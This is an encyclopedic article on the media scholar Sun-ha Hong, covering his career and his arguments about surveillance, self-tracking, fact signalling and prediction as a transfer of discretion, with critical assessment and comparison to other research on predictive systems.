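# Sun-ha Hong: academic career and work on data, prediction and AI

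## Education and academic posts, from Wellington to Chapel Hill

Sun-ha Hong is a media scholar who studies what people believe and doubt about artificial intelligence and other data-driven technologies. He is an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), which he joined in July 2025, with a joint appointment in the Department of Communication and what is now the School of Data and Information Sciences. His profile at UNC's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) lists state surveillance, predictive systems, self-tracking (using devices to measure one's own sleep, heart rate, mood or activity) and the culture of Silicon Valley among his subjects. His first book, *Technologies of Speculation* (2020), is about how collecting data produces guesswork as well as information. His second, *Predictions Without Futures*, is unfinished.

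### Wellington and Philadelphia

Hong took his first degrees at Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand. Simon Fraser University's *Sun-ha Hong*, a staff page from his previous post, lists an honours BA in media studies and a BA in classical studies, both from 2008, and an MA in media studies from 2010. Media studies is the study of how newspapers, television, games and online platforms shape what people know, feel and take for granted. Some researchers in the field measure audiences, while others, including Hong, interpret material such as advertisements and presidential speeches to work out what a listener must already believe to find it sensible.

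He wrote his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, in Philadelphia, and was still there when he published several articles in 2015. In *When Life Mattered* (2015), published in the journal *Games and Culture*, he examined how video games reuse history, myth and ritual. He continued to use myth and ritual in his writing to explain how people come to trust things they cannot check. In *Predictions Without Futures* (2022), an article on visions of the technological future, he was still borrowing a central term from religious studies.

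Hong's article *Presence, or the sense of being-there and being-with* (2015) is closer to his later work. He uses "presence" to mean the learned, mostly unreflective way people sense that they are in company or in public. He argues that this sense does not depend on physical closeness, a visible face or messages that arrive at once. People online can feel that they are in conversation with others while persuading themselves that they are anonymous. His other case is surveillance, where people hear that companies are exploiting their data but do not quite feel it. Hong argues that surveillance gains presence by withdrawing from everyday experience, because something that nobody can locate might be anywhere.

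He developed this idea at length in *Subjunctive and Interpassive "Knowing" in the Surveillance Society* (2015), a response to the Snowden affair. In June 2013, journalists began publishing stories about how the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored telephone and internet traffic. The stories drew on a large cache of secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken with him when he left the country. A common reply in the press was "we knew already". Hong asked what kind of knowing that was, since hardly anyone who said it had encountered the surveillance in person.

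His answer starts from what he calls recession, the withdrawal of surveillance technology from experience. One example is the web beacon, an invisible image one pixel wide that companies embed in a page to record who opens it. A user who has read about beacons could look for them in the page's source code, but nobody does this for every page, so she settles for believing that she could tell if she took the time. Learning more can even widen the gap between what people know and what they think there is to know. Readers of the Snowden stories found out about particular programmes, but also that there were probably others they would never hear of.

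Hong argues that people fill the gap by "world-building", putting together facts, rumours and hypotheticals until they have a picture of the world that is good enough to live by. He found two common ways of doing this. One is subjunctivity, the stance that one cannot know whether something is true but must act as if it were. The standard example is talk of terrorism, where a possible attack is so terrible that officials treat the mere possibility as a fact to plan around. The other is interpassivity, in which people do not believe something, or are not affected by it, but suppose that someone else believes it or suffers it in their place.

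Hong points out that most people knew about surveillance and carried on. He uses this to argue against two other views, that people would rise up against surveillance if someone informed them, and that ideology and misinformation have left them dazed. He cites a 2013 Pew survey in which most Americans thought the law protected their privacy poorly, although by his reading few did much more than delete cookies. He also cites research on risk, which finds that better information does not reliably make people more afraid or more active.

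The evidence for the two patterns is narrower. Hong read the relevant coverage in seven publications, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian*, from the first leak on June 6, 2013 to March 14, 2014, along with prominent statements by Snowden, President Obama and NSA staff. This kind of reading can show which ways of talking were in circulation, but not how many people reasoned in those ways. It also does little to rule out the more mundane explanation that people deleted their cookies and stopped there because they had no stronger option. Hong himself says that recession has a limited range. American police surveillance intrudes rather than withdraws, through house raids, pat-downs and urine tests, especially for poor Black Americans.

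### The dissertation

Hong completed his PhD in 2016 with the dissertation *Data Epistemologies / Surveillance and Uncertainty*. Carolyn Marvin, a professor of communication at Annenberg, supervised it, and Sharrona Pearl and Marwan Kraidy sat on the committee. Hong uses "data epistemology" to mean the study of what comes to count as knowledge when data and algorithms produce it.

Hong defines surveillance as the digital monitoring of people for the sake of prediction, and treats it mainly as a way of producing knowledge and only secondarily as an instrument of control. He defines uncertainty as whatever advocates of surveillance admit their system cannot account for. He argues that these advocates need uncertainty, though one would expect them to play it down, because their promise of knowledge depends on first claiming that there is much people do not know. An agency that asks for the power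 to collect everything has to persuade the public that the next attacker could be anyone. A company that sells body sensors has to persuade its customers that they do not really know how they slept.

The two examples correspond to the dissertation's two cases. One is the Snowden affair. Hong mainly follows the two years after the first leak, but he traces the background to the late 1990s, when the NSA was struggling to justify its budget after the Cold War. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed that, and the agency sought more and more data until one official could describe the policy as "let's collect the whole haystack". Hong notes that earlier whistleblowers, such as the NSA veteran William Binney and the AT&T technician Mark Klein, had exposed parts of the system, but news outlets dropped their stories within days or weeks. He suggests that they may have lacked what Snowden had, a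 pile of documents that looked like proof.

His other case is the Quantified Self, a name for both an international community of people who experiment with tracking themselves, active since 2007, and the consumer industry that grew up around them. The pairing is odd because a secret state programme monitors people who never agreed to it, while self-trackers choose to buy and wear the device. Hong treats them together because in both cases machines gather and analyse data at a level that human senses do not reach, so people have to take the results on trust. The comparison works for that purpose but is less useful for understanding power, where consent and the threat of prosecution make a large difference. The dissertation focuses on knowledge and mostly leaves out that difference.

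The last chapter is titled "Honeymoon Objectivity", Hong's term for the recurring hope that the newest technology will finally provide objective knowledge. He used the phrase and both cases again in his first book.

### Fields and methods

Besides media studies, Simon Fraser University lists critical data studies, science and technology studies, the history of technology and critical theory as the fields Hong usually draws on. Critical data studies starts from the observation that people decide what data to record, how to categorize it and what to leave out. Researchers in the field ask who made those decisions and who gains from them. Science and technology studies (STS) applies the same approach to science and engineering in general. Its scholars study how laboratories, budgets and arguments produce facts and machines.

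STS scholars have long distrusted prediction. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso (2026) attribute this distrust to the determinism and claims to objectivity they find at the core of the idea. They write in *Predictions*, a collection of short experimental texts that includes Hong's chapter "Clock", and their preface calls prediction in the hands of big technology firms a "horror show". Hong's academic prose is more measured, but he writes for readers who largely share that suspicion, which may be why he treats some points as settled.

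Researchers in these fields work with archives, interviews, long observation of a community, and close reading of what people say in public. Hong relies mainly on close reading. For his dissertation, he compared news coverage, advertising, leaked files and enthusiasts' discussions. This method suits his question of how people promoted and argued over surveillance technologies. Advertisements show what a company promised, but they are rather poor evidence of what its customers believed.

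### MIT and Simon Fraser

By September 2016 Hong was a Mellon Postdoctoral Fellow in the Humanities in the Comparative Media Studies/Writing department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the abstract of a talk he gave there that month, MIT CMS/W's *Knowledge's Allure* (2016), he says that promises of better knowledge redistribute authority, credibility and responsibility. The abstract is close to the dissertation but puts more weight on who gains and who loses. That year he published *Data's Intimacy* (2016), an article on the Quantified Self that shares its title with a chapter of the dissertation. He also co-edited a book, which the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Sun-ha Hong* lists as *Space, Place, and Mediated Communication* (2017).

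He still held the fellowship in May 2018, when he gave a long interview for gas.gallery's *take care* (2018), an exhibition on self-care. His first book was then titled *Fabrications*. Asked where the feeling of empowerment in self-tracking comes from, he traced it to the Enlightenment idea that people can find the truth for themselves and act on it. But self-trackers, he said, do this with tools that other people have built for their own ends. He was struck by a wristband that gives its wearer an electric shock for bad habits. The same technique would be punishment in a prison, but it becomes self-improvement when sold in a shop because the wearer administers the shock herself.

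He also described a burden that sellers of such devices rarely mention. Every new way of looking after oneself becomes something a responsible person ought to do, which raises what he calls "personal overhead", the measuring and upkeep needed just to stay respectable and employable. People who cannot afford a Fitbit are tracked in other ways. His example was Amazon, which had recently patented a wristband that could follow a warehouse worker's hand to a particular container.

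Near the end, the interviewer asked what a better relationship with technology would look like in practice. Hong worried that people judge devices by the devices' own standards. Someone who complains that a Fitbit counts steps badly, for example, concedes that an accurate one would raise no problem. He wanted people to use other standards, and suggested thinking of a new device like a new roommate, whose effects on their lives they wouldn't expect to learn from a list of specifications. But he admitted that an alternative is "difficult to visualise", and his criticism is much more developed than his proposal.

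After MIT, Hong moved to Canada to become an assistant professor in the School of Communication at Simon Fraser University. He taught undergraduate and graduate courses on digital surveillance, technological futures, AI and algorithms in society, and misinformation. His graduate students worked on subjects including COVID disinformation on online platforms, beauty apps, and the influence of Romanticism on Silicon Valley's culture. With funding from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, he also began Personal Truthmaking, a project on how people use "truth" and "facts" as weapons.

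On his Simon Fraser University staff page, Hong tells prospective students that he welcomes people from outside communication and is happy to consider any project with a humanistic, cultural, social or historical approach to new technology. To those who mainly want to solve technical problems in AI, or who are looking above all for expertise in quantitative social science, he writes that he is "probably not best equipped to advise you". His research has the same limits. He can show that a hiring algorithm rests on a strange idea of what a score means about a person, but finding out how often the algorithm is wrong about people would take someone with a dataset.

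### Stanford and Chapel Hill

Hong was an external faculty fellow at the Stanford Humanities Center in the 2024–2025 academic year. According to a workshop note (Stanford Humanities Center, 2025), he was studying how ruins relate to visions of the future. His examples included the 10,000 Year Clock, a mechanical clock funded by Jeff Bezos that its builders intend to run for that long. He discussed it alongside the theory of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, who wanted buildings that would leave impressive remains, and the philosopher Walter Benjamin's view that ruins could open the way to a more progressive future.

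Hong took up his post at Chapel Hill in July 2025, with a second affiliation in the School of Data Science and Society. The university then merged that school with the School of Information and Library Science, and the combined school officially started on July 1, 2026, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Carolina's School of Data and Information Sciences launches* (2026). In an earlier interview for UNC-Chapel Hill's *Here's how Carolina's new school got its name* (2026), its dean, Stanley Ahalt, linked the merger to the chancellor's emphasis on artificial intelligence. The new school, which holds half of Hong's appointment, has a mission that includes building data-driven systems and studying how they work in society. Hong's research fits the second of these aims, and he turns away students seeking technical supervision.

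The book project *Predictions Without Futures* spans the last three of these posts. Hong also used the title for the 2022 article and for a public conversation with the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold in February 2024. He was still at Simon Fraser when the University of Michigan's *Predictions Without Futures / Of Cosmograms and Clockwork* (2024) announced the conversation. The book's delay has since become a running joke in his biographical notes. He was going to "one day complete" it in the note for Stanford in May 2025, and to "one day write" it in Hogan and colleagues' 2026 list of contributors.

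## How data collection produces speculation

*Technologies of Speculation* keeps the dissertation's two cases, the Snowden affair and self-tracking. Its subject is datafication, the turning of people's bodies, behaviour and circumstances into data that someone can analyse and act on. The word was still fairly new when the book came out in 2020. Du (2021), in *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*, traces the word's wider use to *Big Data*, a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier.

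Companies and agencies that build data systems say that enough data will give them objective knowledge and let them predict what people will do. Hong argues in *Technologies of Speculation* that the data never cover everything, since a sensor registers only some signals and a database holds only what somebody chose to collect. People still have to make decisions, so they fill the gaps with approximations, guesses and simulated futures. In Hong's account, institutions then treat the results as knowledge, turning approximations into facts and uncertainties into predictions.

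This kind of guesswork is ordinary and often harmless. Hong is more concerned about what happens to someone who disagrees with the result. He writes on his website that employers, insurers and courts increasingly use such data as a stand-in for the truth about a person, and can use it to overrule that person's own account.

### Honeymoon objectivity

Hong had already called this promise honeymoon objectivity in his dissertation. In the book, it is the hope of turning human bodies and their uncertainties into stable, impersonal fact, and it survives each disappointment because people can transfer it to the next device. The first chapter opens with the rise and fall of a sleep tracker made by the entrepreneur James Proud. Hong argues that even when unfulfilled, this hope draws people into a growing market for data and makes problems such as criminal justice look like problems of insufficient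 information.

This differs from the claim that data are biased. If police patrol one neighbourhood more than another, arrest records will overstate its share of crime, and a statistician could in principle measure the error and correct for it. Honeymoon objectivity would remain after the correction. Complaints about bias can even strengthen it, because a vendor can present the next system as free of that bias. In his gas.gallery interview, Hong raised the same worry about complaints that Fitbits are inaccurate.

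The two claims also need different evidence. A researcher can show bias by comparing the records with the population they are supposed to describe, but to show honeymoon objectivity, Hong needs a history in which people attach the same hope to one technology after another and are disappointed each time. Such a history could leave out technologies that fulfilled the hope. The clinical thermometer, for example, largely gave doctors the impersonal facts about fever that they had hoped for.

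### What the public could know after Snowden

Hong's chapter *The Indefinite Archive* (2020) lists surveillance practices that the Snowden documents revealed, including the bulk collection of telephone and email metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when), the tapping of undersea cables and spying on foreign leaders. The NSA also monitored players of online games and looked into the pornography habits of people it called "radicalizers" so that it could discredit them.

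The public could not find out how many files Snowden had taken. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who received them, first spoke of nine or ten thousand documents and a year later of hundreds of thousands. According to a Defense Intelligence Agency report, Snowden had taken 900,000 from the Department of Defense alone. Another estimate was that he had "touched" 1.7 million, which many people misread as the number he took. Snowden could not confirm that he had read all the files he took. As of 2010, even the government had no comprehensive measure of the size or cost of its surveillance apparatus.

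Readers who tried to follow the story encountered code names such as Egotistical Giraffe and slides written for specialists. In a survey from the first week, half of Americans said they were following the news about surveillance "not too closely" or not at all. Hong calls the files a "recessive object" because they also made people aware of how much they did not know. The term builds on his earlier idea of recession. After June 2013, a reasonable person could no longer have no opinion about the NSA, but had to guess at most of what that opinion depended on. He argues that this changed the standard of reasonableness, so that suspicions once dismissed as paranoid began to sound prudent, though he does not claim that millions of people came to feel personally targeted by the government.

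The same uncertainty mattered in court. American plaintiffs must show a concrete injury before a judge will hear their case. After newspapers exposed earlier surveillance programmes in 2005 and 2006, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA and won in the district court. But the programme was secret, so the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their communications, and an appeals court threw the case out because they had only a "mere belief" that it had.

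Hong says that plaintiffs continued to struggle with this after the Snowden leaks, but his account is too pessimistic. One of the first leaked documents was a court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that this gave the ACLU standing and ruled that the bulk collection went beyond what the law allowed. Congress voted to end it a few weeks later. The leaks may have left the public guessing about the surveillance system as a whole, but they gave the ACLU proof that its call records were being collected.

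More broadly, Hong criticizes the belief that transparency fixes such problems by itself. When a government or a whistleblower only releases documents, citizens are left to read, cross-check and judge them. He compares this to privacy policies. One study estimated that if people read the policy of every website they visited during working hours, it would cost $781 billion a year in salaries. Burton (2020), in *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*, rightly adds that Hong does not condemn the leak. Hong objects to treating access to information as the only thing citizens need.

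He is less clear about what else they need. He considers the philosopher Thomas Nagel's proposal that people leave some things unacknowledged so that public life can go on without constant quarrels. But he points out that such tact protects whoever already has power. In Nagel's own example, a man in an academic department silently ogles a woman applying for a job there, and she silently puts up with it. Hong concludes that the boundaries of what people should know and say need redrawing, but gives no rule for doing so.

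### Predicting the next terrorist

The agencies also struggled with too much data. Hong retells a story from Shane Harris's book *The Watchers* about intelligence engineers in the late 1990s who built enormous computerised graphs of the links in their data. They called the result the BAG, for "Big Ass Graph", and learned less from it as they added more data. An internal NSA columnist, the "SIGINT Philosopher" (short for signals intelligence), later warned colleagues that data are not the same as intelligence, but the agency kept expanding its collection.

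More data may not help to identify people planning an attack, because they are so rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning one, and that a system correctly flags 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 2,970 plotters and about three million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. Somebody then has to decide which of the flagged people look suspicious enough to investigate.

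Hong argues that prejudice enters at this point. The hardest case is the "lone wolf", an attacker who acts alone and so leaves few links for a graph to display. Investigators looking for one have to rely on an idea of what a terrorist is like. Hong finds, in cases from the Boston bomber to the Las Vegas shooter, that this search brought back old racial images of the dangerous outsider. He also cites a piece of software that used "Mohammed Badguy" as the placeholder for a real name, as reported in *The Limits of Knowledge in a Data-Driven Society*, the Center for Media at Risk's summary of a talk on the book.

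The placeholder is good evidence of whom the software's makers imagined as a suspect, but weak evidence of whom the system picked out. To establish the latter, a researcher would need to compare the people analysts investigated with the people they passed over, and those records are secret.

In a later chapter Hong sets out three techniques for turning uncertainty into something officials can act on. Two of them, subjunctivity (acting as if an unproven thing were true) and interpassivity (letting someone else do the believing), go back to his 2015 article on Snowden. The third, "zero-degree risk", is new. CUNY's *Book Review*, an unsigned piece for a course on text analysis, explains it as using the language of probability to pursue a total guarantee, such as no terrorist attacks at all. One example is the New York police counter-terrorism budget, which officials justified by citing attacks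 that might have happened. In ordinary risk analysis, officials can stop spending once the remaining danger is not worth the cost of reducing it, but a target of zero gives them no such stopping point.

Sting operations take this reasoning further. In a typical American counter-terrorism sting, an informant or undercover agent befriends a suspect, helps him plan an attack and supplies a fake bomb. Agents arrest him when he tries to set it off, preventing a crime that they predicted and partly staged. In *The futures of anticipatory reason*, Hong and Szpunar (2019) call the future an "epistemic black market" because it lets officials make claims that they would struggle to justify elsewhere. A claim about what a man would have done is much harder to refute than a claim about what he did. Hong and Szpunar add that officials mostly use this freedom to confirm and extend existing forms of state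 control.

Defenders of stings can reasonably argue that someone who presses the button on what he believes is a bomb has shown that he is willing to kill, but this does not show that he would have found a bomb, or even looked for one, without the agents' help. American entrapment law also requires speculation, because the jury has to decide whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime.

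### Trusting the reading over the feeling

Hong finds the same steps in self-tracking, which seems much more innocent. His 2016 article on the subject describes Beddit, a thin strip placed under the bedsheet that senses movement, resting heart rate and breathing. It sends the data to a remote server, and in the morning an app shows the sleeper a score out of a hundred. Each stage moves further from the measurement. A pulse is close to what the sensor detects, but "sleep quality" depends on how the company chose to weigh the signals against one another. Hong calls the underlying information "fairly rudimentary". Targets can be just as arbitrary. Burton cites the book's example of the 10,000 steps a day that many trackers recommend, a number that comes from a Japanese pedometer company's advertising.

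To find out why people trust such numbers, Hong studied more than fifty products and talked to members of the Quantified Self community at their conference and at meetings in New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco. Many had started tracking because averages frustrated them. A person might read that coffee harmed sleep in a study of a thousand people and still not know whether it harmed hers. Her own data seemed to offer an answer that was both personal and objective. Hong uses the term "data's intimacy" for this promise that machines will know people better than they know themselves.

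It comes with a distrust of intuition, which Hong encountered at the community's 2015 expo. Two saleswomen offered him a headband called Thync, which sends electrical pulses into the head and is supposed to make the wearer feel energetic or calm. He felt stinging, heat and some tension. But the makers said that the device worked beneath conscious awareness, so even if he suspected it was snake oil, what he felt could not count as evidence against it.

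People may defer to sleep trackers in the same way. Real Life's *sleep subjects* observes that users may come to expect a device to tell them how their sleep felt, which they might have known already. Burton describes a man who wakes up rested and then reads on his watch that he slept terribly. Von Feldt (2022), in *Sun-ha Hong, Technologies of Speculation*, quotes Hong's term "data-sense" for the gradual merging of human and machine sensibility that results. The readings matter more when other people can see them. In the 2018 interview, Hong mentioned that the insurer John Hancock was trying out sign-up bonuses for customers who shared their Fitbit data. The company said it would not use the data to set premiums, but Hong doubted that this would last.

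The evidence is better here than in the Snowden case because Hong spoke to users. But people who attend self-tracking conferences are unusual. Many build or modify their own devices, and they may defer to a score less readily than ordinary customers do, or care about it far more. In *Data Feelings*, Watson and Lupton (2026) study everyday attitudes more directly, through online workshops in which participants discussed and wrote about their personal data.

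### Is all measurement speculation?

An obvious objection is that every measurement involves inference. A thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded, and the reader infers the temperature. Nobody calls the result speculation, because people have tested thermometers thoroughly. Researchers can test trackers too, for instance by comparing a wristband's pulse reading with an electrocardiogram. Sometimes people should also trust a reading over what they feel. Hong's 2016 article mentions a skin patch from Sano Intelligence that monitors glucose and potassium in the blood and alerts a doctor to dangerous levels. People cannot reliably feel their potassium level, so a patient who trusted her intuition over a working patch would be mistaken.

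Hong replies in *The Indefinite Archive* that he does not think the public has fallen for a sham. He writes that any way of making sense of the world relies on some presumptions about the unknown. He takes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas the view that certainty is an institution, meaning that people feel certain where their society has agreed to stop doubting. So he accepts that all measurement involves inference, and asks who decides when the doubting stops. The book's conclusion adds that accuracy and efficiency cannot settle whether a technology is legitimate, since these are the technology's own standards. A perfectly accurate sleep tracker, for example, would not settle whether an employer should know how its staff slept.

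The point about employers seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it covers most of the cases that worry Hong.

The reply about presumptions creates a bigger problem. If all knowledge rests on them, then calling data technologies speculative does not separate a pulse reading from a terrorist profile. The two differ largely in accuracy. Anyone with a stopwatch can check the pulse reading, but nobody can check a forecast of an attack that the police then prevented. The book gives readers moral grounds for objecting to a measurement, but no test for telling a sound inference from a bad one. Hong wrote in 2016 that he was not studying whether particular devices succeed or fail. That is a reasonable limit for a media scholar, but it fits poorly with his claim that data often produce as much speculation as information.

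### Reviews

Burton, Du and Von Feldt do not press this objection in their published reviews, which mostly restate Hong's argument, with some remarks on how he makes it. Burton warns that the writing "dances back and forth" between concepts instead of following a clear line, but thinks the style suits a subject with so many connections. Du finds the book more readable because it uses the Snowden affair as a guide through a large field. She also notes that the loaded word "speculation" in the title reveals Hong's standpoint, and that he seldom sounds enthusiastic about a data-driven society.

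The CUNY reviewer makes the most practical complaint, that someone who analyses texts by computer will find few, if any, new methods in the book. The reviewer still finds some use for it, observing that software that removes punctuation treats a text "as if" it had none, which is a small example of subjunctivity.

Some of the praise comes from people with ties to Hong. Burton was at Simon Fraser University when Hong taught there, and Rowan Melling, who reviewed the book in *Technology is political* (2021), was Hong's doctoral student. The technology journalist Brian Merchant put the book first in his account of the year's academic books on technology and called it the most "alarmingly overlooked" of them. Hong reproduces Merchant's praise on his website.

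### Facts as political weapons

Hong's chapter "'Fuck Your Feelings': The Affective Weaponisation of Facts and Reason", published in the same year as the book, is about people who use the language of objectivity against each other. "Affective" here means emotional. The slogan sets facts against feelings, but it also expresses a feeling, contempt, and a speaker can enjoy it without citing any facts.

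Hong calls this behaviour "fact signalling". According to his Simon Fraser University staff page, it is a polarised practice, amplified by online platforms, of casting the other side as irrational and antimodern. In his Personal Truthmaking project, Hong considers it alongside recycled visions of a technological future in which algorithms and AI will supply objectivity automatically. In both cases, people claim the authority of objective truth before showing that they have it.

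In *Fact signalling and fact nostalgia in the data-driven society*, Hong (2023) uses the idea to challenge the usual account of "post-truth" politics, in which the public has stopped caring about facts, partly because of online platforms. He sees a loud and aggressive commitment to facts and reason in the same arguments. The "nostalgia" in the title is for an imagined modern past that gives this commitment its authority.

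The term "fact signalling" needs careful use, because a person can signal loyalty to facts and also have the facts right. A doctor who loses patience with an anti-vaccine campaigner may sound much like a pundit who shouts about reason, but the difference is whether the evidence supports what they say. Someone who dismissed both as fact signallers without checking the evidence would be doing what Hong accuses fact signallers of doing.

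## Prediction as a transfer of decision-making power

In *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion* (2022), Hong argues that a predictive system changes who gets to make decisions, and that this matters more than whether its forecasts come true. Companies and public agencies usually defend such systems by pointing to their accuracy. Hong presented the paper in Seoul at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a computer science meeting. In 2023 he published an article with the same title and central argument in *Big Data and Society*, a social science journal.

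### The argument

Lawyers use "discretion" for an official's freedom to choose between lawful options. Hong uses it more broadly, for "the everyday ability to define one's situation". A cashier has discretion in this sense if she can decide that she is too ill to work. A teenager has it if a police officer takes his word that he is waiting for a friend.

Hong starts with the historical argument that new methods of producing knowledge have long moved decision-making power towards the people who control the method. Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" is a standard example. In American machine shops of the late nineteenth century, skilled workers largely decided how to do a job and how long it should take. Taylor had managers time the work with a stopwatch and hand out written instructions. Once managers accepted the stopwatch reading as the time a job took, a machinist's own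 estimate carried little weight.

Hong calls prediction a "relational grammar", meaning that it sets the roles people play towards one another. The client of a prediction, such as a manager or a police department, receives the forecast and chooses what to do about it. The target, such as an employee or a resident, lives with the result. Hong calls the gap between them "speculative inequality". He adds that making people more predictable for the client often makes life less predictable for the target.

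He concludes from this that prediction is primarily a way of extracting and concentrating discretion, and only secondarily a way of knowing the future. This claim goes further than his premises, which show at most that prediction shifts power. A client may want the power and the knowledge equally.

### Predicting productivity

The transfer can happen even when the software works. Suppose a shop needs about 100 hours of work a day. The manager used to post the schedule two weeks ahead and was wrong by 20 hours a day on average. Each wrong hour cost the shop $20 in wages for idle staff or in lost sales. New software cuts the error to five hours a day, partly because the schedule is now made later, using the latest sales figures and weather forecast. The shop saves $1,800 over a six-day week, but staff get only two days' notice of their shifts.

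Six employees each work three weekdays and have children at a nursery that requires a week's notice and charges $80 a day. They used to book three days, but now they don't know which three they will work, so they have to book all five. This costs each of them an extra $160 a week, or $960 in total. The shop gains more than the parents lose, so the software looks like an improvement overall.

But suppose the same software would have been wrong by 12 hours if the manager had run it two weeks ahead. Then eight of the 15 hours saved come from better forecasting, which is worth $960 a week and costs the staff nothing. The other seven come from deciding later, which is worth $840 to the shop and costs the parents $960. Hong's argument is about those seven hours, when the manager gains certainty by making the parents less certain. A law can target those hours without restricting forecasting. Oregon,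 for example, requires large retailers to post schedules two weeks ahead and to pay staff for later changes, but doesn't limit how well they can forecast.

Hong places workplace prediction in a long tradition of "extracting discretion as a means to extract labour power". Labour power is Marx's term for the capacity to work, which an employer hires by the hour and then has to turn into actual work. A worker who controls her own pace can hold some of that capacity back, so an employer might want control as well as information. But the historical tradition is not evidence of how often today's software takes discretion from workers.

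Some evidence suggests that workers notice the loss. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite research on child welfare offices where caseworkers manipulated what they entered into a risk assessment to get the result they wanted, because they had no other way to regain some agency. These caseworkers were the tool's users, so a tool's clients and its targets can work in the same organisation.

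### Predicting crime

Hong argues that prediction in policing is extractive by design because existing interests determine what gets measured and what persistently does not. American police departments, for instance, keep detailed records of arrests, but in 2015, when *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began counting people killed by the police, the federal government had no complete count. A department can therefore forecast residents' behaviour much more easily than residents can forecast the department's.

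Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which the police used to predict who might be involved in violence, is a good test of Hong's view. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm's creators had wanted to offer social services to the people it identified, but that the list played a larger part in arrests. It mostly identified young Black men, and RAND's evaluations found no benefit from the programme. The score didn't require the police to treat a young man on the list as either a suspect or someone in danger. They were free to treat him as a suspect even if he might have described himself as in danger.

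Critics of predictive policing more often say that it is inaccurate or racially biased. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes both criticisms. Developers assumed they could forecast crime by location, much like earthquakes, although social processes do not follow fixed laws. In some cases fewer than 1% of predictions were correct, and in others the software disproportionately flagged Black neighbourhoods.

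Inaccuracy and bias are serious problems, but Hong's complaint is about who gets to decide. Even if Chicago's list had been perfectly accurate, and equally so for every racial group, the police would still have decided whether a name on it led to an offer of help or an arrest. Better data and a fairer model might reduce errors and bias, but they would not give the people on the list any say in what happened next.

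### Failing on its own terms

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a more conventional method. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then make a decision about that person, and ask whether these systems are as accurate, fair and efficient as vendors claim. They compiled a list of 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential in detail, including COMPAS, which courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

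They find seven recurring flaws, some of which concern the prediction itself. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and developers often have to predict a proxy for what they care about. Optum's ImpactPro, for example, predicted patients' healthcare costs as a substitute for their medical needs, although people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest. The population a model is used on may also differ from the one it was trained on. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants awaiting trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions.

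The remaining flaws appear even when the predictions are good. A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision, equal error rates can leave an old inequality in place, and people change their behaviour to suit the score. Proper appeals also use up the savings that justified automation. Without such appeals, 30,000 parents in the Netherlands had no effective way to correct the record after an algorithm wrongly accused them of welfare fraud, and the government eventually resigned.

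Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. Their evidence is broad, but they chose the eight cases for their impact, so those cases may not represent the other 39. They also have only partial or circumstantial evidence for some of the flaws.

Their definition is also narrower than Hong's. It leaves out PredPol, which sends officers to places instead of scoring individuals, and it would leave out the invented shop's software, which forecasts customers. But one of their examples comes very close to Hong's argument. They imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Wang and colleagues point out that the state would learn more about its drivers, but parents could no longer plan when to buy a car or whether to move somewhere that requires a drive to school.

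A regulator would probably find *Against Predictive Optimization* more useful than Hong's argument, because a regulator can check a vendor's claim about accuracy. Hong's argument matters most when that claim turns out to be correct.

### Can a tool restrain the powerful?

The most serious problem for Hong's argument is that people with power already use their discretion badly, so someone facing a prejudiced judge might reasonably prefer a predictive model. Wang and colleagues, who criticize such models, accept that human judgment is noisy, biased and often arbitrary. Liu and colleagues cite research going back to the 1950s which finds that statistical models, on average, outperform people with the same information.

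Legal scholars also dispute the idea that following a general rule means giving up discretion. *Facts, Policy, and Discretion*, an article in the *UC Davis Law Review*, argues that a decision has to rest on reasons, and that reasons apply beyond the facts of one case. An official who adopts a guideline for her own decisions is therefore still exercising discretion. This argument applies only partly to risk scores, because many of them come without the reasons that a guideline can include.

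In New Jersey, a prediction tool seems to have restrained officials. In 2017 the state moved away from money bail and began using an algorithmic risk assessment to inform pretrial release decisions. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention. If the score caused that fall, judges lost some discretion but defendants gained a great deal, because they could go home, keep their jobs and look after their children.

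But New Jersey changed much else at the same time, and the racial composition of its jails stayed the same. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, better isolates the score's effect. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment only for randomly selected defendants. Seeing it made almost no difference to their decisions overall, though they became more lenient towards women. The trial may understate the effect, because judges may be more inclined to ignore a score they see only intermittently. Even so, it offers little evidence that a score will restrain judges, as some hope, or replace them, as others fear.

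The New Jersey case is consistent with the idea that prediction redistributes discretion, but it suggests that the transfer can favour the person being assessed. To help explain when, Liu and colleagues compare predicting whether a released defendant will reoffend with the technically similar task of predicting whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. A judge sees the reoffending score before deciding whether to release someone, and a high score can mean jail. Hospital staff see the readmission score after discharge and use it to direct extra help. Doctor and patient also both want to avoid a return, while a judge may fear the publicity if a released defendant commits a crime. So the extraction Hong describes depends on how an institution uses a prediction, and he is wrong if he means that it is inherent in prediction.

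### Judging predictions by their effects

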